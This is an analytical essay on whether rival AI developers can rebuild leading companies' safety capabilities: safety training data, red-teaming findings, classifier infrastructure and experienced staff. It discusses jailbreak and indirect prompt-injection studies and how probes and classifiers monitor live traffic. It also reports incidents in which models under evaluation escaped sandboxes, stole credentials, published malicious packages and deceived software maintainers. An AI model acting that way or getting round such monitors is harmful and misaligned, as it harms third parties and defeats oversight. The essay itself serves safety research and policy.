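Companies that develop self-driving cars face a similar choice about whether to share their crash data. In 2023, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from different organisations who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes (*My Precious Crash Data*, 2025). None reported using safety-critical data from outside their organisation to design vehicles, and one said that even the biggest companies have only their own. All twelve saw benefits in sharing, and one said it was wasteful for so many test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area to record the same streets repeatedly.

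Their companies kept the data to themselves anyway, partly because they saw it as a competitive asset. Several interviewees also feared that outsiders could work out from the data how a company designs its cars. The recordings could reveal the sensor layout, features still in development and the situations in which the vehicles fail. A company's choice of what to record also reflects what it considers dangerous. For example, one team searched its recordings for people lying on the ground, because cyclists often end up there after a serious collision.

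The data was also expensive to prepare. Raw recordings have no labels, and an infrastructure manager complained that there was no easy way to find the twenty situations in which a vehicle had performed worst. One company had built an annotation department of 600 to 700 people, all in the United States.

This is mainly evidence of withholding. Finding and labelling the events is expensive, but a company could hand over the finished files for much less. Companies also feared that the files would give away their designs, which suggests that the knowledge in them is easy to transfer. The data was still somewhat sticky, because companies stored it in many formats and built their own tools to search it, so a recipient would have to adapt the files or build similar tools. Privacy was a smaller obstacle than one might expect, since most companies already blurred faces.

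Twelve interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, all of them gave a Western view, and nobody checked their accounts by watching them work. The interviewees may also have overrated their data, as one of them suggested by saying, "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage."

Language-model developers have similar reasons to withhold their logs. A file of false refusals and missed attacks would help a rival improve its own classifier and help an attacker find weaknesses in the original.

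### Rebuilding safety training with open data

If private data is essential, outsiders who follow a published method with public data should get clearly worse results. Several groups have tried to reproduce *deliberative alignment* this way. The method, which OpenAI published in December 2024, trains a model to recall the relevant safety rules and reason about them before it answers.

The developer starts with a mixture of harmful and harmless requests and sorts them by type. A strong model receives each request with the relevant rules, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer trains a second model to produce the same reasoning and answer without seeing the rules. Finally, a judge model scores the second model's new answers for safety, and further training makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

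OpenAI described the method but left others to find their own rules and examples. To supply these, *STAR-1* (2025) defined eight categories of harm and set out a policy for each, using the usage policies that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic publish for their customers. A model wrote reasoning and answers that followed these policies. The training set had only about 1,000 examples.

Other groups soon built similar sets, mostly for smaller models trained on DeepSeek's outputs (*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, 2026). The teacher model affects the result. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), larger teachers produced fewer harmful answers in the training data.

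The choice of public dataset also affects how much safety a developer can restore. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested models that had become less safe when developers trained them to reason. Further training on DirectRefusal, a set of short refusals, cut their harmful score by 59.6 percent, while SafeChain, whose examples include reasoning, cut it by only 29.1 percent. The models also became worse at reasoning tasks, so a rival with open data can recover much of the lost safety but may lose some reasoning ability.

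The most complete open recipe comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents how Ai2 built its Olmo 3 models, and Ai2 released the training data and code along with the weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-weight model, taken from different stages of training. The Instruct version answers directly, and the Think version reasons first. The table shows how often five of these twelve versions gave unsafe answers on two public tests.

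| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training on how to answer | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after imitating good replies | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final version | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after imitating good replies | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final version | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The open recipe's final Instruct version gave 90 percent fewer unsafe answers than the base model on SORRY-Bench and 72 percent fewer on AILuminate. The final Think version gave about 80 percent fewer on SORRY-Bench and 57 percent fewer on AILuminate. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the recipe. Most of the improvement came from training the model to imitate good replies. The next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies, made both versions less safe. A rival therefore needs the right mixture and order of data, as well as the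 data itself.

These scores don't show how far the open models lag behind closed ones such as Claude or GPT. Anthropic's red-teaming results aren't comparable, because they count successful attacks by determined testers on a model protected by classifiers, whereas these tests count unsafe answers from a model on its own. A fair comparison would run open and closed models through the same test, with the same judge.

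Even then, a gap could have causes other than private data. The closed model might be much larger, or its developer might have spent more on the final rounds of training. Testers who used the company's service would also be measuring its classifiers. The model might also refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. The Olmo results show how much such choices can matter. On AILuminate, the final Think version gave unsafe answers three times as often as Instruct did after its first stage, though both came from the same institute and the same base model, and all the data was public. So a threefold gap between a closed model and an open one would not prove that the closed model's developer had better data.

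OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would make a more informative comparison. OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment and released the weights, so outsiders can test it without any classifiers. The models being compared would still differ in size and earlier training. Isolating the effect of the data would require training two copies of the same base model, one on public data and the other on a leading developer's private data. Only a company with access to the private data could run that experiment.

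### Can a text file replace a dataset?

If a model can write the training examples, a developer needs only a set of written rules and a capable model to make a safety dataset. Rivals can write their own rules, and anyone can download a capable open model, so safety data would hardly be an obstacle to them.

The argument holds up well for training examples. *STAR-1* built its rules from public documents. *ThinkSafe* removes the need for a stronger teacher by having the model being trained generate its own safe answers, and its team published the code and the generated data. Labels are not a serious obstacle either. Cunningham and colleagues compared labelling their probe's examples with labels from the synthetic pipeline and with scores from a classifier that Anthropic had trained from Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than the one in its second classifier. The two methods worked about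 equally well, so a rival without a strong classifier could use the pipeline's labels.

The text file contains many decisions about what to allow. A model can generate many variations on a rule, but it can't identify which rule is missing. If nobody thought to include beekeepers, the synthetic data probably won't include them.

More synthetic data is also a poor way to check whether synthetic data resembles real use. Google DeepMind's selected probe flagged 11.48 percent of harmless synthetic conversations that discussed security over several turns. This figure is useful for comparing probes, but it predicts how often the probe would flag real security engineers' conversations only if the synthetic ones resemble them, which a developer can check only by looking at some real conversations.

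Real and synthetic data work best together. A developer that finds one beekeeper's request that was blocked can have a model write hundreds of similar requests and train on those. Self-driving companies likewise recreate variations of a dangerous situation in simulation. This method reduces the number of real conversations a company needs, because a single example of each problem may be enough. That narrows the advantage of a company with much more traffic, but a rival with less traffic still needs the first real example.

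### What a rival would have to redo

A rival could start by downloading public prompts and an open model, then write its own rules, generate examples and train the model on them. The dataset need not be enormous, since *STAR-1* used only about 1,000 examples. The rival would then pay specialists to label borderline cases in each field it wanted to guard, and to relabel them whenever its policy changed. Most of its effort would go into choosing the right mixture of training data, because the public recipes produce such different results.

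Money helps less with the next step. The rival would have to release its product, review what its safeguards blocked, look for misuse they missed, and correct both kinds of error. At 10,000 conversations a day, it would take 100 days to reach one million, enough to estimate the false-refusal rate in the example above fairly precisely. It would take more than eight years to reach 30 million, by which point it could expect to have seen the rare misuse. A company with 10 million conversations a day would reach 30 million in three days.

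## Findings from red-teaming

A rival that copies a published safeguard also needs to know how people get past it. Developers pay testers to find out but usually publish only part of what they learn.

### What a finding contains

A red-teaming finding starts with an input that makes the system misbehave. A developer that knows only the input can block it and near-identical ones. Other inputs may trigger the same weakness, so someone has to identify the weakness and design a fix. The developer can write down the input, the weakness and the fix, but the tester also gains a better sense of where to look next, which is much harder to put in a report.

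Anthropic developed its exchange classifier through this process to stop attacks that had got past the 2025 system. Cunningham and colleagues also checked how useful such attacks would be. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. An attack that damages the model's answers this much is less dangerous than its success rate suggests, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that does less damage.

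*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a tester's experience adds. The team, which works with the research organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. Software combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the forbidden requests in one of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

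| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The tester's attacks were 12 times as likely as random ones to succeed against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini. Part of this skill can be written down. Timm and colleagues compared the two sets of attacks and found that the tester repeatedly used a few blocks that raised the success rate and left out others that did little. A novice with a list of those blocks would probably do much better than chance. But the tester's attacks succeeded in the same models and fields as the random ones, only more often. Because the experiment used a fixed set of blocks, it couldn't measure the separate skill of recognising a weakness that nobody has listed.

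### The price of one serious fault

Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system. It took 30 hours to discover, but the effort behind it should be counted as all 1,736 hours, nearly a working year for one person, because Anthropic could not have known in advance which tester would succeed.

A test that finds so little still provides information about how hard the system is to break. Suppose that every attempt has the same small chance of success, and that a test of this length would turn up λ serious vulnerabilities on average. The chance of finding at most one is then

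P(0 or 1) = e⁻ˡ(1 + λ), where l = λ

If the true rate were higher than 4.74 in 198,000, or about one in 42,000 attempts, Anthropic would have had less than a 5 percent chance of so good a result. This gives it reason to think that testers like these need tens of thousands of attempts to find a fault, but it can't conclude that only one fault exists. The real bound is looser because attempts are not independent. Someone who sends 500 versions of one bad idea learns less than 500 people with different ideas.

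FAR.AI's attacks found plenty of weaknesses in Grok and Gemini, which also makes the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more informative, since weak attacks can't explain them. However, the attacks were all fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's answers. Those methods cost more and can work particularly well against the most robust models.

Even a long test can miss a fault that someone else soon finds. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's release turned up no universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users from 12 June until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

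According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic called the finding an edge case and said that less capable models could spot the same software flaws, though it had an obvious interest in playing the matter down. The new classifier also changed the system, so the pre-release tests no longer exactly matched what customers were using. A rival with a different model, classifier and blocking threshold can infer even less from Anthropic's results.

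### Whether different models share weaknesses

A rival would gain a great deal from seeing the inputs that break one developer's model if those inputs usually break other models too, and little if they don't.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on commercial models. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email, web page or file for an AI agent to read while it works for someone else. In a public contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba.

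Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. Of the attacks that beat Qwen, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1 percent worked on Sonnet 4.5. Weaker models therefore seem to have many of the faults that testers find in a strong one, plus others that the strong one lacks.

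Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would exaggerate the overlap. But attacks often failed on a second try even against the model they had originally beaten, so a rate well below 100 percent doesn't mean that the weakness is absent. Some weaknesses were widespread. One template, which a single contestant submitted in 63 slightly different versions, succeeded in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and against nine models.

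Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, ran a more controlled comparison using small models trained on 25 datasets. For each dataset, they used three models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each of the resulting 150 models. The table counts a jailbreak as reliable if it worked at least 90% of the time.

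| What two models have in common | Reliable jailbreaks on one that were also reliable on the other | Success of one model's most effective tenth of jailbreaks on the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same original training, with safety examples reordered | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| The same data, but separate training runs | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Different data | 58.7% | 91.9% |

The strongest jailbreaks worked almost as well on a model trained on different data, but their ranking was less stable. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on a model from a separate training run in 27 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent when the models differed only in the order of their safety examples. A rival given a leading developer's findings would therefore have a good list of attacks to try, but would still have to work out which faults were worst in its own model.

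These models had at most a billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial systems. They were also easy to break, which makes overlap more likely. Most had the same safety training, whereas competing companies use their own. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* is more relevant because it tested commercial models from competing companies.

Two other studies also found substantial overlap. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) sorted model behaviour into a grid of 625 cells and recorded where attacks on five models succeeded. For any two models, both failed in 48 to 69 percent of the cells where at least one did. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared pairs drawn from 20 open models and found that jailbreaks transferred better between models whose activations represented text in similar ways, and that transfer was never weak between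 very similar models.

On balance, the evidence suggests that different developers' models share weaknesses, so one developer's findings are useful to its rivals. They are most useful when a company with weak safeguards receives them from a company with strong ones, and much less useful the other way round. However, all four studies measured whether attacks carry over from one model to another, and none tested whether one developer's fix would work for another developer. A rival that learned of a weakness might still have to train its own classifier to cover it.

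### How findings go out of date

The exact wording of an attack loses its value fastest. FAR.AI's researchers rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the well-known versions. The underlying weaknesses last longer. In the prompt-injection contest, two of the three most successful strategies were forms of persuasion that researchers had described well before the contest.

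A new model can make many findings obsolete at once. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected worked 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because some of the attacks were chosen because they had worked on the older model, and none because they had worked on the newer one. Progress can also be uneven. In FAR.AI's study, the tester found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four fields.

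A developer's own findings also lose part of their value when it trains a new model. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new training run may need its own red-teaming, even if the data stays the same. In *Manifold of Failure*, three Anthropic models shared 48 to 55 percent of their weak cells with one another, and 53 to 56 percent with models from Meta and Mistral. Anthropic's older findings may therefore be no more useful for its next model than another company's.

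Old red-teaming findings remain useful for testing new safeguards. Anthropic compared its probes on exchanges from earlier red-teaming, using only those from testers whose work had never gone into training the classifiers. It also set the threshold of an earlier first-stage classifier to catch the vast majority of attacks in its internal collections. A new company has no such collection, but could assemble a weaker one from public jailbreaks.

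### Why developers withhold them

Publishing a working attack gives it to attackers as well as to other developers. A company can protect its own users by fixing the fault first, but publication still exposes users of any other model with the same weakness. The findings that would help other developers most are therefore often the most dangerous to publish.

Researchers publish only the least dangerous material and share the rest selectively. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Participating companies received the attacks on their own models and on open ones, and only the British and American government AI security institutes received everything. Anthropic's competitors therefore did not receive the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, even though those attacks transferred best to their models. FAR.AI likewise removed details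 from its public report, but gave the full version to leading developers and offers it on request to governments and established researchers.

Developers could share a file of attacks, or a written account of a weakness and its fix, with almost no effort, so these findings stay private because developers withhold them. Anthropic and several partner companies have drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which could let developers warn one another about a finding without disclosing the input.

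### Repeating the tests

A rival with weak safeguards could find its first faults cheaply. Random search with FAR.AI's tools cost about $58 per universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5 and $278 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures exclude the cost of building the tools and the set of forbidden requests, but most of the components came from public sources. Fixing these faults would bring the rival's safeguards closer to those of the leaders without any of the leaders' private findings.

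Each further improvement takes more work because the remaining faults are harder to find. A rival might need well over a thousand hours of testing to find one serious fault in a system as robust as Anthropic's production system. It would need skilled testers, forbidden questions with a marking scheme, and specialists able to judge whether an answer was dangerous. It would then have to fix each fault, check that harmless requests still got through, and test again. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards in their study to more than a year of such rounds. A rival could run more tests at once, but it can't test a fix before it has found the fault, and it would have to repeat much of the testing for a new model.

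## Internal tools and operating routines

After training and testing a classifier, a developer still has to run it on live traffic and respond to what it flags. This takes software inside the system that serves the model, and staff who know how to handle alerts. Research papers describe some of the software but very little of what the staff do.

### One flagged request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical and disguises the question as a riddle. The first steps below follow published designs from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The later steps are a general outline with invented numbers, and their arrangement varies between developers.

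The serving system passes the request to the machines that run the model, and a probe scores each token as the model writes. To run the probe, engineers have to get the model's activations out of serving software tuned for speed. A large model usually runs across several chips, each holding only some of the activations. Each chip can compute its share of the probe's score, and the system adds the shares.

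Speed also limits the choice of probe. An attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole text, so it might seem to need a fresh calculation at every token. Kramár and colleagues published a shortcut. If A is the average so far, Z is the sum of the weights so far, and a new token has weight w and value v, then

new average = A + (w / (Z + w)) × (v − A)

For example, if A is 0.5, Z is 4, w is 1 and v is 3, the new average is 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. Any developer can now copy this method, which needs only A and Z for the next step and so lets the system discard the activations of every earlier token.

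The riddle pushes the probe's score past its threshold, and the serving system sends the exchange to a second classifier while the model keeps writing. If the model produces 50 tokens a second and the second classifier takes 0.4 seconds, the model will write another 20 tokens before the result arrives. The developer can hold those tokens back, which slows the service, or show them and risk revealing part of a harmful answer. The developer also has to decide what the system should do when the second classifier is overloaded. Blocking every escalated exchange would anger thousands of harmless users, and letting them all through would give attackers a reason to cause the overload.

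In this case the second classifier agrees with the probe, and the system cuts off the answer. At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05 percent, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would block 5,000 of them. Reviewing each for five minutes would take staff more than 400 hours a day, so software has to group the flags by account and rank them. A single flag on a chemistry student's account may never reach a person, but this user has sent 30 versions of the riddle, so a reviewer opens the account's history. The reviewer can warn the user, restrict the account or close it, and then look for other accounts the same person controls.

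The reviewer also notices that the model answered an earlier version of the riddle, which means the safeguards have a gap. Engineers reproduce the attack, search past traffic for other people who used it, add similar examples to the training data and retrain the classifier. Before they switch on the new version, they can run it in *shadow deployment*, where it scores real traffic but blocks nothing. Cunningham and colleagues measured their production system this way for a month. A developer can do this only if its serving system can run a second set of safeguards beside the live ones and record both sets' decisions.

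### How much of the work is infrastructure

The author credits in *Constitutional Classifiers++* give a rough measure of how much work went into infrastructure and monitoring. Cunningham and colleagues list 15 of the paper's 29 authors in this category, 14 for building the systems that run the probe and classifiers and one for monitoring real traffic. They credit three people with developing the probe, two of whom are also among the 15.

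Comparing 15 with three exaggerates the difference, because another three people developed the exchange and two-stage classifiers. That makes six people working on the design of the safeguards, still less than half of 15. Author credits also don't show how many hours each person worked, and some of the 15 may have contributed only briefly. But the pattern at Google looks similar. Kramár and six co-authors thank 15 other people by name for adding probes to the production versions of Gemini.

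Training probes on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones because the activations did not fit in the memory of Google DeepMind's AI chips. Google does not publish the size of Gemini's layers, but the Gemma model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example gives an idea of the problem. One of its layers produces 4,096 activations per token. At two bytes per activation, the activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes, and those for a thousand such prompts take up about 8 terabytes. An AI chip typically has tens or hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory.

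The researchers had to load the data in portions, mixing long and short prompts so that the training data stayed consistent throughout. Standard software did this slowly, so they wrote their own and optimised it, which raised chip utilisation about fivefold. A rival who read the paper's one-paragraph description would still have to write and debug the program.

However, a rival can avoid most of this extra compute, since the probe that Google DeepMind selected did almost as well when trained only on short prompts. Probes also take little compute to train, so the 22-fold increase starts from a small base. The number of authors is therefore a better guide to how much work a rival would still have to do after reading the papers.

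Advice about infrastructure may also fail to carry over from one company to another. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk so that researchers can test new probes without running the full model each time. They note that Anthropic's researchers instead recommend generating activations during training. Each approach probably suits its company's probe design, since Google's probe uses activations from one layer and Anthropic's uses all of them. In a model with 46 layers, saving activations from every layer takes 46 times as much storage as saving them from one.

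### What a group knows and its members don't

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that much of what a firm can do lies in its *routines*, the regular ways in which its members work together. Each person knows their own job and how to respond to signals from colleagues, but nobody has to know the whole routine. The firm retains a routine mainly by continuing to perform it.

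For example, the engineer on duty at three in the morning might get an alert that a classifier is blocking ten times as many requests as usual. She knows that a colleague changed a threshold the day before. That colleague knows that a large school district has just joined the service, and a reviewer on another team has seen that the blocked requests all concern the same chemistry homework. Together they can work out within minutes that there is no attack. None of them could have written instructions for this beforehand, because each knew only part of what mattered and did not know which part the others would need.

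A routine belongs to a group, unlike tacit skill of the kind Polanyi described, which one person can take to a new employer. A rival that hires an engineer from the group therefore doesn't get the routine, because her part in it relied on knowing which colleagues to ask, and they still work at her old company.

Nelson and Winter also distinguished a firm that copies its own routine from one that imitates a competitor's. A company opening a second office can send staff from the first, and they can check the original routine whenever something goes wrong. An imitator cannot observe the original, so it has to fill the gaps by trial and error. Its routine may still turn out just as good, since it doesn't have to be identical to work.

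A company can write down part of a routine as checklists, contact lists and rules about who may close an account. Other developers could copy these documents if the company shared them, but they would find it harder to copy the practice of using them together. A company can rehearse this practice with staged incidents but learns it best from real ones.

### Evaluations that reached real companies

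In 2026, several developers found that their models had broken into real organisations during tests. Most of the tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do, so they rely on the test environment being cut off from the internet.

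OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, reporting that several of its models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, searched 141,006 runs, and found three incidents by the following day. Irregular, a testing contractor, had provided all three environments.

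In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company online, and extracted credentials and several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

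Other developers had used the same contractor, Irregular. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) links it to incidents involving OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic. OpenAI's incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported it on 4 August and attributed it to a test environment that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. The next day, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*). Irregular had run that test too.

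| Developer and incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Run by Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | May | By late July | 18 September | Yes |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | 21 July | No |
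| OpenAI, website with the fictional target's name | Unconfirmed | By late July | 4 August | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Unconfirmed | By late July | 5 August | Yes |

The "late July" entries rely on Irregular's statement that it told all the affected developers then, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Some of them may have known earlier. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular's account did not give a total number of incidents, so there may also have been more.

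### Whether a warning could have come in time

Secrecy does not seem to explain why the fault lasted from April to July. Anthropic reports that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review, and that the two victims it had reached had not noticed the intrusions either. If this is right, nobody alerted Irregular after Gemini's test in May. It is unclear whether anyone at Google noticed at the time.

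Anthropic concludes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Irregular described the Google and Meta incidents as the same fault, so if someone had spotted it during Anthropic's April test, Irregular might have fixed it before Google's test in May. This assumes that Irregular would have checked every client's environment and had time to do so.

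The warning spread quickly once it was given. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and told Irregular on 27 July. If Irregular told the other developers in late July, they heard within four days. Google's silence until September therefore probably did little harm to Irregular's other clients. The published dates don't show whether the warning prevented another break-in, because the dates of the OpenAI and Meta tests are unconfirmed. Irregular also paused the evaluations that had gone wrong in OpenAI's case.

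The lesson was hardly new. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls blocking internet access during tests one of the "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The failure was in the routine. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment did have access, and neither company checked for a mismatch. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

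To act on the warning, Anthropic had to search its past tests, which it could do only because it had kept the transcripts and had tools to go through them. Its July review still missed the January incident, and it took a scan of about 481 million transcripts to find it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A developer with poor records could have received the same warning in July and never learned whether it applied.

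### What open tools provide

Developers can use some tools built by others instead of building their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released an evaluation framework called Inspect in 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a way to score the results. Inspect runs the tasks on almost any model, records every step and can confine the model's commands to a sandbox. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, replaced its own platform with Inspect.

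Anthropic released Petri, which runs on Inspect, in 2025. A tester describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an assistant discovering fraud at the company it works for. One model then plays the users and simulates the tools for the model being tested, and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. A test that might have taken an engineer days to program can be ready in minutes.

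These tools let a small developer run many of the tests that a large one runs and compare its results with published ones. They also spread conventions, such as a common log format, that make it easier for one organisation to check another's work.

Users of tools such as Petri and Inspect still have a lot to build themselves. AISI used Petri to test whether Claude and GPT models working as research assistants would sabotage safety research, but had to develop its own software to make the setting resemble a real AI company. Petri's scores depend on the model that acts as judge, so a developer has to check a sample by hand. Inspect's sandbox provides only the isolation that the tester sets up, and a test that simulates a network of several machines has many more connections that the tester could misconfigure.

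AISI's own experience shows that publishing a good framework does not guarantee safe tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models created fake GitHub identities, manipulated software maintainers and sent deceptive emails during AISI's testing. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what an agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

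Both tools are also for testing. Neither one blocks answers in a live service, ranks flagged accounts or decides whom to call at night.

### Building the machinery again

A rival that already serves a model to the public could build on the engineers it has on call for outages and the software it uses to record traffic and send alerts. It could also download Inspect and Petri, and hire a contractor for specialised tests. Irregular has said it is preparing a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, which could supply a checklist.

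The rival would still have to connect a probe to its own serving software, provide enough computing power for the second classifier at busy times, and build a way to run new safeguards in shadow deployment. Judging by the credits at Anthropic and Google, this could take about 15 people, perhaps not full-time. Neither company has published what the work cost. Copying another company's code would save less work than it might seem to, because the code would rely on that company's other internal systems. A small developer with one model and a simpler service would need less of everything.

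A rival developer would also have to hire and train reviewers, decide who may close an account, and keep test records in a form that staff can search. Before each test of a dangerous ability, someone would have to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, even if a contractor had set up that environment. The check may take only minutes, but the rival has to assign it to one person and make sure it happens every time.

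## Experienced staff, and AI systems that do their work

A developer that lacks good tools and routines can try to hire people who have worked with them elsewhere. Experienced safety staff know much that their employer's documents leave out, and they take some of that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

### What the documents leave out

Papers mostly describe the design that worked, while staff also remember the ones that didn't. Someone who spent three months on a dead end can save a new employer the same three months by mentioning it. Staff may also know why an approach failed. For example, a team might drop a classifier because it blocked too many harmless requests, and only the people involved would remember that a batch of training examples was mislabeled. Someone reading only the written record would think the idea was bad, though it may deserve another try.

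Experience also helps with ambiguous test results. In an invented example, a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks before safety training and 25 afterwards. The model may have lost some of the skill, it may be refusing to use it, or the test software may have broken. An evaluator who has seen such a drop before reads the transcripts of the 15 tasks the model no longer solves and finds that in 12 of them a download failed before the model could start. The model is therefore almost as dangerous as it was before the training, despite its lower score.

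Staff may also recognise when a threshold has stopped being right. Suppose that a probe checks text in short stretches, and that each harmless stretch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a block. If the stretches are independent, the chance of wrongly blocking a conversation of n stretches is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

For a chat of 100 stretches this is about 0.1 percent, and for a coding session of 5,000 stretches about 4.9 percent. A threshold that worked well for chat would ruin a coding product. An engineer can work this out from the formula, but only if she thinks to check, and someone who has been through such a launch will check beforehand.

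### How weapons designers learn judgement

The best study of how such knowledge can disappear is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). Drawing on the history of weapons programmes and interviews with American designers, the two sociologists argue that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers, they would lose part of the ability to build them. Anyone who tried again later would have to reinvent much of it. MacKenzie gives a fuller account in a chapter of *Knowing Machines*.

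By the late 1980s weapon designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but these only approximated what happens in an explosion. Designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured energy came within 25 percent of it. Test explosions were too expensive and politically sensitive to use for every question, so designers relied on judgement about which parts of a program to trust and how heat, ageing or a manufacturing flaw would affect a weapon. A factory that scratched a component, for instance, would ask designers to decide whether the scratch mattered. Designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

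One designer tried and failed to write all this down in a classified textbook. New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another thought it had about seventy.

The interviews also suggest what happens when such people leave. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958, and towards the end some senior staff left. Designers came to rely on their computer predictions and trust them more. One interviewee remembered that young designers especially believed the calculations once the "old timers" had gone. Similarly, if an AI safety team's best red-teamers left, the remaining staff could keep running the old tests and mistake every clean result for proof that the system was safe.

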